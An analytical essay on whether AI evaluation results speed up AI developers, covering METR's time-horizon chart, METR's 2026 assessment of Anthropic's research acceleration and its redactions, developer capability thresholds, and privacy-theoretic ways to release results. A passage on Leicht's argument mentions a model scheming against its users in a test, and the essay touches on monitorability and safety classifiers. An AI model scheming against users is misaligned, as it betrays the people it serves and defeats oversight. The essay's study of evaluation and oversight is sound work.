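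Some of METR's choices limit the competition that a chart can create. METR doesn't publish a leaderboard or colour models by company, and it keeps many tasks private, though mainly to protect the test. It also discusses risks and limitations alongside the results. These choices make the chart less useful to a company that wants to boast or train on the tasks, but they don't hide the trend. The researcher mentioned stronger options, such as publishing less often, seeking less publicity or making a worse benchmark, but found none of them appealing at present.

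An OpenAI researcher who joined the discussion thought that outsiders exaggerate how much AI companies care about benchmarks, since companies now have hundreds of millions of users, most of whom have never heard of a benchmark result. The researcher wrote that OpenAI had reasons to care about long tasks and AI research tasks, but that these reasons had nothing to do with METR's benchmark. This account is first-hand, but outsiders can't check it. It is consistent with what METR's David Rein said in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI safety. He said METR concentrates on software, cybersecurity and AI research because it worries most about AI that speeds up its own development, but also because developers were already focusing on these areas.

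### Attention and investment

The essay's strongest examples are of a third channel, in which results attract attention and money to the whole field. In January 2026, Pat Grady and Sonya Huang of the venture capital firm Sequoia wrote that if there was one exponential curve to bet on, it was the performance of AI agents on long tasks. Extrapolating METR's trend, they projected that agents could do a full day of expert work by 2028 and a century of it by 2037. The essayist also cites an article in *The Atlantic* that used METR's chart as evidence against an AI bubble, and an OpenAI employee who called the chart "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend".

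That employee and the OpenAI researcher above can both be right, because one was writing about markets and the other about the company's research. An investor can act on the chart without knowing which of ten runs is best or why models fail. The investor's money then pays for computing and staff that improve many capabilities, including ones METR never tested.

A small increase in investment could matter because it affects every developer at once. As an illustration, if the computing used to train leading models quadruples each year and capability depends on it, a permanent 1% increase would bring each later model forward by about 2.6 days, and a 10% increase by about 25 days. Nobody knows whether the chart raised investment by 10%, 1% or not at all. The Sequoia article shows that investors cite the chart, but they might have invested just as much without it. The essayist infers an effect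 on funding partly from the view that venture capitalists follow one another.

One commenter on *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* objected that METR released the chart on 19 March 2025, so it could not have affected models released before then. This is right about the early part of the trend, but the chart could still have affected later models. The commenter also argued that the trend was closer to a law of physics than to Moore's law, since it reflected growing models, data and computing and didn't depend on anyone's will. But growth in computing depends on funding. Rein described the trend as closer to an economic model, with competing companies putting in growing resources, and thought it might slow if the economy could no longer fund larger data centres. If so, investors' beliefs could affect the trend.

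Evaluation results also get attention outside the industry. *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, a sceptical LessWrong post, points out that the time horizon was the main input to the AI 2027 forecast of when powerful AI would arrive. Millions of people, including the Vice President of the United States, have read, watched or heard that forecast. The writer concedes that governments seem to learn from such evidence, and thinks the time-horizon chart shifts power from the general public to governments, investors and AI companies.

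The essayist wants evaluators to keep their influence over research but use it differently. He or she praises METR's tests of monitorability, which measure how well people can oversee what a model is doing. A developer that wanted a better result on those tests would have to make its models easier to oversee.

### How to tell the channels apart

No one in this dispute has measured how much each channel contributes. The essayist relies on articles that cite the chart, the METR researcher on the absence of expected signs, and the OpenAI researcher on experience inside one company. Truong et al. and Dave et al. study simulated developers.

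The channels should affect different developers and capabilities, which would make it possible to measure them separately. Run selection helps only developers that receive results for several of their own candidates. Research-direction guidance can help any developer that hears about the test or its results, but mainly on the capability being tested. Extra investment should help most developers on most capabilities. If companies that had never submitted a model began to improve faster on a newly tested skill, but not on similar untested skills, that would point to research-direction guidance.

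An evaluator could measure how much results help a developer choose runs by testing batches of candidate runs, returning the scores for a random half of the batches, and then using new questions to compare the runs the developer kept from each half. To measure how much results help developers choose research directions, several evaluators could finish a set of new benchmarks together and publish them in random order, some months apart. Faster progress on the skills whose benchmarks came out first would suggest that publication had redirected work. But if developers knew the other benchmarks were coming, they might prepare for them too, and the comparison would underestimate the effect.

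The effect on investment would be harder to isolate, because investors all see a chart at about the same time. Researchers could show a chart to a random half of a group of investors and ask them all how they would divide a fund, but survey answers may not match what people do with real money.

The timing of METR's chart is only weak evidence. In September 2025, six months after its release, Rein's best guess was that time horizons had been doubling every four months since 2024. If so, the faster pace began before the chart existed, with no obvious jump after it. But Rein had very low confidence in this estimate, and a new research programme or data centre could easily take more than six months to affect the models that METR tests.

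## What do safety researchers lose when results are coarse or withheld?

When an evaluator withholds the details of a result, developers get less guidance about what to work on, but safety researchers lose those details too. Researchers use results to forecast when a capability will arrive, decide when a developer needs stronger safeguards, check developers' claims and persuade policymakers. A pass-or-fail result is much more useful for some of these purposes than for others.

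### Forecasting from passes and fails

Suppose the best models score 30%, 40% and 50% on the 400-question test in three successive years, and researchers believe that a dangerous skill begins at 70%. A forecaster who sees the scores can fit a line through them and estimate that, if models keep gaining about 10 points a year, they will reach 70% in about two years, give or take half a year. A forecaster who sees only whether each model passed a 70% bar can't tell whether models are improving or have stayed at 30%, because the result is three fails either way.

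A yes-or-no test is therefore informative mainly around when models cross the bar. With a standard error of 2.5 points, the outcome is in doubt only while a model's true accuracy is within about 5 points of the bar. With accuracy rising 10 points a year, models pass through that range in a year. Before then they nearly always fail, and afterwards they nearly always pass. A verdict that the forecaster was already 99% sure of conveys at most 0.08 bits.

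This is an argument for a graded scale, but the scale can be coarse. If the evaluator reported only which 10-point band each model fell into, the report would convey about 1.5 bits about a model's accuracy across the field, compared with 2.0 for the exact score. A series of such reports would still show the trend.

Graded tests also stop being informative once models answer nearly every question. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* (2025) explains that models master new benchmarks too quickly for any single one to show a long-term trend. No benchmark had questions both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR's time-horizon study avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks on a single scale, based on how long the tasks take humans.

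### Setting safeguards, checking claims and persuading

A pass mark works better for safeguards, because a rule that requires them above a certain score needs only a pass or fail result. But that result can come too late. Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, it plans by then to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. This work can take many months, so it has to start before the AI reaches the threshold. An evaluator can add a lower pass mark as an early warning. In the example above, a pass mark of 60% would give about a year's notice, but only someone who knew how fast scores were rising could tell that it was a year and not a month.

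A verdict is enough to check a developer's claim only if the claim is about the bar itself and the checker trusts the test. Most of the important claims are broader. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported that conclusion. It could not have reviewed the argument if it had received only the words "very low". Much of the evidence came from internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, which Anthropic had only summarised for the public. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

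Policymakers can easily understand a pass-or-fail result, and a law can refer to one. But Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, points out that people who see the same result often draw opposite conclusions. If a model schemes against its users in a test, people who were already worried see a dangerous capability, while sceptics reply that the testers prompted it to misbehave. The two sides would then disagree about whether the model had crossed a threshold for scheming. A pass-or-fail result can settle such an argument only if both sides agreed beforehand on the threshold and the test conditions.

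Leicht also doubts that the detail in finer results reaches the public, because he thinks a model that does something alarming 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so half the time. He would like evaluations to lead to clear recommendations, ranging from "don't release this at all" to release without limits. Such a recommendation is as coarse as a pass mark, but policymakers who doubt it will ask for the evidence behind it. He also worries that if developers keep releasing models after alarming results and nothing bad happens, opponents of regulation can cite those releases as a reason to ignore the next warning.

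### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. A year earlier, METR (2025) had said it wanted to start assessing the risk from each AI company as a whole instead of one model at a time. It had already read private Anthropic material in March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6.

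This time METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz, a blogger who quotes much of the assessment, reproduces METR's summary of what they could see:

- benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks;
- records of how efficiently Anthropic trained its models and how much computing it used;
- headcounts, and estimates of how much progress particular staff had contributed;
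- surveys in which staff estimated how much AI helped them;
- spending on AI agents, and documents about research that AI had done on its own;
- about 15 interviews with key staff, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

Two Anthropic researchers who specialised in measuring this kind of acceleration also often met with METR. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

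METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the old one. That range matters a great deal to anyone planning safeguards, because a capability that was 18 months away at the old rate would arrive in about 14 months at 1.3 times that rate and in 6 months at 3 times.

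The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, whose training runs ended between July and October.

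METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI in research, mostly as an assistant to human researchers. In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated those answers as very weak evidence. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would halt progress within 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its view had changed several times as it received more information. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team.

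METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose that they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it was trying to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

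METR says in its report, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to fit it together. Readers can't weigh this evidence themselves or compare it with evidence from elsewhere, so they have to rely on METR's judgement far more than METR thinks ideal for questions this important. METR included a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

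### The defence and the critics

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he thought it would be wrong to publish the causes of the speed-up in detail, because they were commercially sensitive and other developers could use them as "a roadmap" to speed up their own work, which would increase the dangers METR had warned about. He said Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off and promised that it would publish its own analysis within weeks.

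His argument relies on the evidence guiding rivals' research direction. A rival could not use METR's evidence to choose between its own training runs, but if it learned which methods had worked, it could copy them. If the evidence showed, say, that one way of using AI agents accounted for half of the speed-up, every other developer would know to try it next.

The philosopher Toby Ord read the public evidence differently, and Rodriguez describes his objection as the strongest she had seen. One of the models in the trend, Mythos, came from a much larger training run, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord thought the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of the analysis that Anthropic had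 not redacted.

Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't take the argument further. Ord's figure lies within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but Ord can't examine that evidence and Shlegeris can't show it to him. Outsiders can still make some checks. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to test METR's result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. However, the acceleration looks smaller when Anthropic's models are compared with those of other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or may have tuned its models less closely to the tests.

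| METR's finding | What outsiders can check | What they can't check |
|---|---|---|
| Index scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | Scores of released models | Scores of unreleased models, which they can see on a chart but can't reproduce |
| Faster growth in training compute was not the cause | Rough outside estimates of Anthropic's computing | Anthropic's own records |
| AI use accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up | Whether the timing fits, since the speed-up began around when Claude could write code alone for hours | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
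| Nothing seen so far should halt progress within 12 months | Whether progress has slowed by late 2027 | The redacted analysis of possible bottlenecks |

The coarse conclusion did persuade some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. He said he had been badly wrong and now takes much more seriously the idea that superintelligence could arrive within one or two years. People who know METR's work may accept its judgement without the evidence, but a legislator who doesn't know METR has less reason to. Leicht also warns that opponents of regulation will look for conflicts of interest among evaluators. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

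### Whom the redactions affected

METR acted as an intermediary. Anthropic supplied the data and received the full report, while the public got the shortened version. The intermediary in the secure protocols described earlier would instead keep a result from the developer. The redactions were meant to keep information from Anthropic's rivals, but safety researchers lost the evidence too, because rivals can read anything that is public.

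For people who worry that evaluations help developers, this is close to the worst way to divide the information. Anthropic, the developer under assessment, got an outside analysis of what was speeding up its research and what might slow it down, while independent safety researchers got only the headline conclusion. Anthropic may not have learned much, since it already had the data and its own specialists had helped with the analysis. But METR's section on bottlenecks is the kind of analysis that could help a company decide what to fix next.

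Rivals still got some guidance from the public version. They now know that an outside group with deep access thinks Anthropic is benefiting from heavy use of AI in research. This probably didn't surprise OpenAI, which was already aiming to build an AI researcher by March 2028. A smaller company that had doubted the approach may have learned more.

Outsiders can't tell whether safety or profit decided what Anthropic removed, and McCandlish gave both reasons. A company that cared only about profit would hide its most effective research methods, and so would one that cared only about preventing a dangerous race. Anthropic did have a strong commercial interest. It was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its prospectus as a business plan centred on building AI that improves AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects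 to lose to its rivals if it doesn't build such AI.

Commercial and safety motives would lead to different redactions only in unusual cases. A finding that embarrassed Anthropic but taught its rivals nothing would be worth hiding only for commercial reasons. METR can tell whether the full report contained any findings like that, but outsiders can't, and METR had no power to overrule a redaction.

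Someone who isn't a rival could read the full report and judge whether the stated reason fits each redaction. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as a condition of getting a report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would get the evidence to policymakers without necessarily giving it to other developers. But if legislators or their staff leaked the details, McCandlish's worry about a roadmap would apply in full.

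### Announced capability levels

Developers also publish coarse results. OpenAI has two thresholds for its models' cyber capability, "High" and, above it, "Critical". Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. A model can be below both of a company's thresholds, between them or above both, so each announcement conveys at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. If Anthropic places a model between CB-1 and CB-2, the public can't tell whether the model is close to being able to help someone develop a novel weapon or far from it.

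These levels are less informative than a similar-looking pass mark from an outside evaluator would be, because the developer sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests and decides whether a borderline result counts. Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on those decisions.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", which put it below the threshold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public statement was accurate, but it didn't show readers how close the figure was to the threshold. If the uncertainty was proportionally as wide as in METR's later estimate, there was about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2.

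METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the same report that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Readers of the public report could not have worked this out. They could see only that Anthropic rated the risk "low", and perhaps notice, as ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) did, that Anthropic sounded less sure than before because models had mastered its best tests.

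Three months later, in a filing on 10 November, Anthropic changed its verdict and announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. Someone who received only a yes or a no would need to know which of the two it referred to.

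The definition also leaves room for argument about whether the whole acceleration counts or only AI's contribution. Suppose progress has doubled and 80% of the increase comes from AI. The doubling would meet the threshold if the whole acceleration counts, but AI alone would have sped progress up by a factor of only about 1.8. Before the November filing, Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read both the assessment and Anthropic's policy, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

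A coarse level can be enough to hold a developer to its promises. Anyone can check whether a company announced reaching a level and then published the promised safeguards. This works only if the company sticks to its own threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that developers should honour a threshold even when they think a particular case shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will find reasons not to count it. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger evidence before they do so in response to a pending release.

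Coarse or withheld results make it much harder for safety researchers to check that safeguards work. In the August risk report, Anthropic disclosed that one of its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, had a gap that affected its protection against known chemical and biological weapons. The gap lasted eleven months before Anthropic noticed it and revised its earlier assessment of the risk.

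## Is an evaluation that helps only safety researchers impossible in principle?

Anthropic's redactions kept evidence from safety researchers as well as from rivals. An evaluator might do better to publish a result that safety researchers can use and developers can't. Decision theory proves only that if a result changes what anyone should believe about an AI system's capability, somebody could use it to make some decision better. People who think no result can help safety researchers without helping developers rely on a stronger claim, roughly that a developer can use any result that changes those beliefs to choose a more capable system.

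### What decision theory proves

Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous skill. A test has a one-third chance of raising that figure to 50% and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 20%. A bet wins $70 if the model has the skill and loses $30 if it doesn't. Before the test, the bet breaks even on average. Someone who sees the result can take the bet at 50%, where it gains $20 on average, and refuse it at 20%. Seeing the result is therefore worth about $6.67.

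The same construction works for any informative result. The bet is on a statement whose probability the result might change, at odds that make the bet break even on average before the test. The possible probabilities after the test must average to the probability before it, so if the result can change the probability, some outcomes must raise it and make the bet profitable.

Blackwell's *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) developed a general theory of such comparisons. It describes an experiment by how likely each result is in each possible state of the world. One experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person who sees its result can do at least as well as with the other's. For each action, the person's expected payoff is a straight line when plotted against their beliefs. The best payoff they can expect is the upper edge of these lines. That edge never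 curves downwards, so spreading beliefs further apart can't lower the average payoff.

Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, proved in general that this ranking matches a statistical one, in which one experiment ranks below another if anyone could imitate its results by adding randomness to the other's. For example, a pass-or-fail verdict is never more useful than the score it is based on.

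But a result can be useful for one decision and worthless for another. If the bet won only $20 and lost $30, the person would refuse it even at 50%, so the test would be worth nothing to them. A test is worthless whenever the same action is best whatever the result. Many pairs of experiments also can't be ranked, because each is better for some decisions. An evaluator who wants to help safety researchers but not developers needs a result that can improve the researchers' decisions but not the developers'.

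### Publishing an average

Suppose a developer has two runs whose true accuracies, *A*₁ and *A*₂, are independent draws from the same normal distribution. An evaluator tests both and publishes only their average. The developer wants to know which run is better, which depends on the difference *A*₁ − *A*₂. The covariance between the average and the difference is

½ (variance of *A*₁ − variance of *A*₂) = 0,

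because the two variances are equal. For quantities calculated by adding and subtracting independent normal ones, zero covariance means full independence. The developer therefore learns nothing about the difference. Each run still has a 50% chance of being the better one, and the selection value of the average is zero.

An outsider learns a lot from the same figure. In the running example, the field's models have a spread of 10 points and the developer's two runs differ from their common level by about 1 point each. With 400 separate questions for each run, the average score gives about 2.5 bits of information on the pair's average accuracy, compared with 2.0 bits from a single score, because averaging cancels some of the chance error. A public result can therefore be very informative about capability but no help in choosing between the runs that produced it.

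Publishing the higher of the two scores, without saying which run got it, also doesn't help the developer choose between the runs. If the developer had no reason to favour either run beforehand, swapping their names would change neither its beliefs nor the published figure, so it must still regard them as equally promising. The same argument works for any number of runs, for non-normal distributions, and for any summary that ignores the names.

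The developer can still learn something about the size of the gap from the maximum, however. Suppose it expected both runs to be about 50% accurate, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the test makes no errors. If the published maximum is 50%, the other run is on average 0.8 points worse; if it is 52%, the average gap is 2.1 points. The developer still can't tell which run is ahead, but a larger expected gap gives it more reason to pay for its own test.

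A commenter replying to Christiano proposed pooled reporting, which would publish only the best result on each task across all the models tested. The public and policymakers would still learn how capable AI had become, but no company could cite its own score.

Publishing the best result on each task can overstate what any one model can do. If five models each solved an independent random half of the tasks, together they would solve about 97% of them. Publishing the highest total score avoids this problem, although much of the top scorer's lead may still be luck.

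### How a developer can undo the pooling

A developer that knows one of two scores can work out the other from the average. If the average is 50% and one run scored 51%, the other scored 49%. If two rival companies each enter one model, each can calculate the other's score the same way.

Even a rough test result of its own may be enough for a developer to use an average to choose between two runs. Suppose it has tested one of the runs on 2,500 questions, with a standard error of 1 point, but has no idea how well runs of this kind usually do, beyond the 10-point spread of the field. Choosing by that result alone gains only 0.04 points over a random pick, because the developer can't tell whether 51% is good or bad. Knowing only the exact average of the two runs gains nothing. Using both gains 0.33 points, out of a possible 0.56, because the developer can compare the tested run with the average.

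The developer could also submit overlapping groups of runs. If it submits ten runs and then resubmits nine of them, it can calculate the missing run's score from the two averages. If the evaluator publishes maximums instead, the developer can resubmit half the runs. If the maximum stays the same, the best run is in that half. Repeating this finds the best of ten runs within four resubmissions, as long as the evaluator gives each run the same score every time.

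The developer needs none of these tricks if it wants to choose a recipe rather than a run. It can submit ten runs made with its old recipe one month and ten made with a new recipe the next. If the new recipe is truly 1 point better and all the errors are independent, the two averages rank the recipes correctly about 80% of the time, compared with about 60% for scores from one run of each. Pooling reduces the effect of luck in individual runs, so the pooled result is better for comparing recipes than the detailed result it replaced.

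Pooling also fails when the developer is less sure about one run than the other. Suppose it expects 50% from both, but one run uses a cautious recipe with a spread of 1 point and the other an experimental recipe with a spread of 3 points. Suppose also that the test makes no errors. If the average differs from 50%, the experimental run probably accounts for most of the difference. The developer should therefore expect that run to be 3.2 points ahead if the average is 52%, and 3.2 points behind if it is 48%. Choosing a run this way gains an average of 1.0 points over picking at random, which is 80% of the gain from seeing both scores.

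To prevent all this, an evaluator could choose one model from each of several companies in advance and publish only the group's average score, once. With five companies, a developer whose new model scored 5 points higher would raise the next average by only 1 point and would have trouble separating this from changes in the other four models. But safety researchers also couldn't tell from the average which company's model needed stronger safeguards.

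### When a release can hide one thing and reveal another

Information theorists have worked out when a release can reveal something about a useful quantity, which the recipient should learn about, without revealing anything about a private one. A release has perfect privacy if it is statistically independent of the private quantity, so seeing it does not change anyone's beliefs about that quantity.

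Calmon, Makhdoumi Kakhaki and Medard (2015) proved in *Fundamental limits of perfect privacy* that, when the useful and private quantities each have a limited number of possible values, a useful release with perfect privacy exists if and only if their smallest principal inertia component is 0. These components are numbers from 0 to 1 that measure how strongly features of one quantity are related to features of the other. Roughly, the useful quantity must have some feature that reveals nothing about the private one.

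*On Perfect Privacy and Maximal Correlation* (Rassouli and Gündüz, 2017) gives an example of such a release. It can be read as a test result that falls into category A, B, C or D, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The private fact is whether a developer's new data filter helped. The chance that it helped is 30% if the result is A, 80% if B, 50% if C and 40% if D, for an overall chance of 46.25%. Publishing the category would therefore reveal some information about whether the filter helped.

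The evaluator can instead publish one of three messages, chosen partly at random, with probabilities that make each message mix the categories in the right proportions.

| Message | How often the evaluator sends it | What the reader can conclude | Chance that the filter helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | A (67.5%) or B (32.5%) | 46.25% |
| 2 | 15.4% | A (18.75%) or C (81.25%) | 46.25% |
| 3 | 14.8% | B (15.6%) or D (84.4%) | 46.25% |

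The reader learns 0.91 bits about the category and nothing about the filter. Publishing the category itself would convey 1.75 bits and leak only 0.13 bits about the filter. In this case, an evaluator has to give up nearly half of the useful information to prevent that small leak.

Such a scheme always exists when the useful quantity has more possible values than the private one. But for correlated, normally distributed quantities, Rassouli and Gündüz proved that none exists if the releaser sees only the useful quantity. Any informative release, however rounded or blurred, then reveals something about the private one. An evaluator who had only the average of the cautious and experimental runs would be in this position, and any informative report would also reveal something about which run was ahead.

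The result changes if the releaser can see both quantities. An evaluator with both runs' scores can publish a weighted average that puts 90% of the weight on the cautious run and 10% on the experimental one. Because the experimental run has nine times the variance, this average has zero covariance with the difference between the runs. The developer learns nothing from it about which run is better, while an outsider who knew only the spread of the field would still gain about 3 bits of information about the ordinary average.

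The weighted average is an example of a more general method. In *Privacy Preserving Signals*, Strack and Yang (2023) consider a bank that wants to predict whether applicants will repay their loans, using information that must be independent of characteristics such as race. One way to do this is to give the bank each applicant's percentile within their own group. Percentiles are distributed the same way in every group, so they reveal nothing about which group an applicant belongs to. The weighted average likewise shows how high the two runs' average is compared with other pairs that have the same gap.

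Strack and Yang proved that, when the useful quantity is a single number, every perfectly private release is either a rearrangement of these percentiles or a noisier copy of such a rearrangement. If the recipient cares only about the expected value of the useful quantity, the plain percentile is the best release. For other decisions, different rearrangements may be better, so there may be no single release that suits every safety researcher.

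An evaluator might accept a small leak in exchange for more information. *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025) describes how to construct the best releases of this kind. The method first finds the least informative release that leaks exactly the permitted amount, then adds as much information as it can without leaking more.

However, counting bits would be a poor way to judge this trade-off. In *On Perfect Privacy*, Rassouli and Gündüz found that for correlated, normally distributed quantities, allowing any leak raises the limit on useful information from zero bits to infinity. The releaser can achieve this by cutting the scale into tiny intervals, numbering them in a repeating cycle and publishing the number of the interval that contains the value. This is much like publishing only the distant decimal places of a score. It can convey any number of bits, but a regulator couldn't use them.

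### When both sides want the same fact

All of these methods fail if the fact that safety researchers need is the one the evaluator has to hide, because a release that is independent of a fact can't reveal anything about it. *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability* (2026) points out that if people's payoffs depend only on the private quantity, all perfectly private releases are equally useful to them, because none changes their beliefs about it.

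In the two-run example, a regulator needs the general level and the developer needs the difference, so the evaluator can report one without the other. But a researcher might want to know whether a new training method makes models more capable, perhaps to forecast how fast AI will improve. A developer deciding whether to adopt the method needs the same answer. METR's analysis of what was speeding up Anthropic's research raises this problem, because the causes of the speed-up matter to both forecasters and rivals.

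The two needs may also overlap only in part. *Private Private Information* (2021) proves that if signals are independent of each other, the bits they separately convey about a question can't add up to more than the question's entropy. Suppose the question is whether a model has crossed a threshold, and both answers are equally likely, so the entropy is 1 bit. If a company's secret evidence conveys 0.9 bits about the answer, a public statement that reveals nothing about that evidence can convey at most 0.1 bits. METR's public conclusion could be more informative than such a statement because METR let the redacted evidence influence it, but rivals can therefore infer a little about that evidence from the conclusion.

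Hiding each model's individual result is a different goal, and it can work against the safety researchers. Rassouli, Rosas and Gündüz (2019), in *Data Disclosure under Perfect Sample Privacy*, study releases that reveal collective properties of a dataset but nothing about any single entry. Suppose two models each have an independent 50% chance of passing a test, and the evaluator publishes only whether they got the same result. This reveals nothing about either model alone. A developer that knows its own result can work out the other model's, but a regulator who sees that the results match can't tell whether both passed or both failed. Publishing an average would instead reveal something about each model's level, which the regulator wants, but nothing about which of two equally uncertain runs scored higher.

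### Dwork and Naor's impossibility result

The developer that combined the average with its own test had what privacy researchers call auxiliary information. In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database shouldn't let anyone learn anything about an individual that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can guarantee this, because people may have auxiliary information.

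They illustrate the problem with a database that gives the average height of women of different nationalities. Suppose exact height is private, and an adversary knows only that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This reveals little by itself, but the adversary can combine it with the average from the database to work out her exact height, even if she isn't in the database.

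The proof turns any useful database into a key for a secret message. Suppose the secret is 1011, and the database's answers contain enough unpredictable information to produce four random-looking digits, such as 0110. Someone who knows the data compares the two strings and writes 1 wherever they differ, which gives 1101. To anyone without access to the database, 1101 looks random. An adversary with access can produce 0110, reverse the comparison and recover the secret. The proof also covers databases that add noise to their answers, because it extracts the digits with a method that tolerates small errors.

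This proof shows that for each useful database, some auxiliary information would expose some secret, which is a much weaker claim than that every useful evaluation helps developers. It doesn't show that any real adversary has that information, and Dwork and Naor call the adversary in their proof "arguably contrived". A developer would also have to learn something that improves its choice, whereas in the privacy problem, learning the secret is already the harm.

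But an evaluator still has to guess what each developer knows. Strack and Yang's results also cover releases that protect a secret from someone who already has certain information, provided the releaser knows what that information is. The 90-to-10 weighted average hides which run is better only if the developer's uncertainty about the two runs is 1 point and 3 points. If the developer has privately tested one of the runs, its uncertainty about that run is different, so the weights are wrong.

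Dwork and Naor's preferred remedy is differential privacy, which limits how much the published result can depend on any one person's data. Adding or removing that person can change the probability of any output by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where ε is a small number. A common method is to add random noise in proportion to how much one person could change the result. In an average of ten models' scores, one model could change the result by about 10 points. At ε = 1, the noise would have a standard deviation of about 14 points, more than the spread of scores across the whole field.

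Even then, the guarantee would be for single models. For a group of *c* entries, the permitted factor grows to *e*^(ε*c*), about 22,000 for ten entries at ε = 1. A developer comparing whole batches of ten runs could therefore still learn from the averages. Differential privacy is designed to let people learn about groups, and a recipe's average performance is information about a group.

The two cases also differ in who receives the answer. Dwork and Naor explain that with a public database, the legitimate user and the adversary are the same party, so no secret key separates them. Safety researchers and developers are usually different people, so an evaluator can give a key to the researchers alone. For instance, the evaluator could flip a coin in private, tell only a regulator how it landed, and publish the true verdict if it was heads or the opposite verdict if it was tails. The regulator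 could work out the true verdict, but everyone else would see only a random "pass" or "fail".

Georgiadis, in *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, studies a more general version, in which a message should reveal a fact to people who already know something else and reveal nothing to anyone who doesn't. The coin flip is a simple case of the one-time pad, a cipher Shannon proved perfectly secret. Such a result can inform a regulator without informing the developer, so the mathematics doesn't rule out an evaluation that helps only the regulator. The regulator still has to keep the key secret and avoid revealing the result through its response.

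### Skills that developers don't want

Some people defend tests of dangerous skills on different grounds, arguing that AI companies mostly want to make money and have no interest in making their models better at helping terrorists build biological weapons. A company may see every score and still not use any of them to increase the skill. In decision-theory terms, the scores have no value for raising the skill because the company never wants to raise it.

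Critics reply that a dangerous skill is rarely separate from useful ones. Suppose a company wants more general ability, but its only scores for ten similar runs come from a 400-question test of a dangerous skill. If general ability also has a spread of 1 point, picking the top scorer raises it by an average of 0.40 points when its correlation with the dangerous skill across those runs is 0.7, and by 0.17 points when the correlation is 0.3. Nobody knows the correlation among one developer's similar runs, and it could be lower than across the field.

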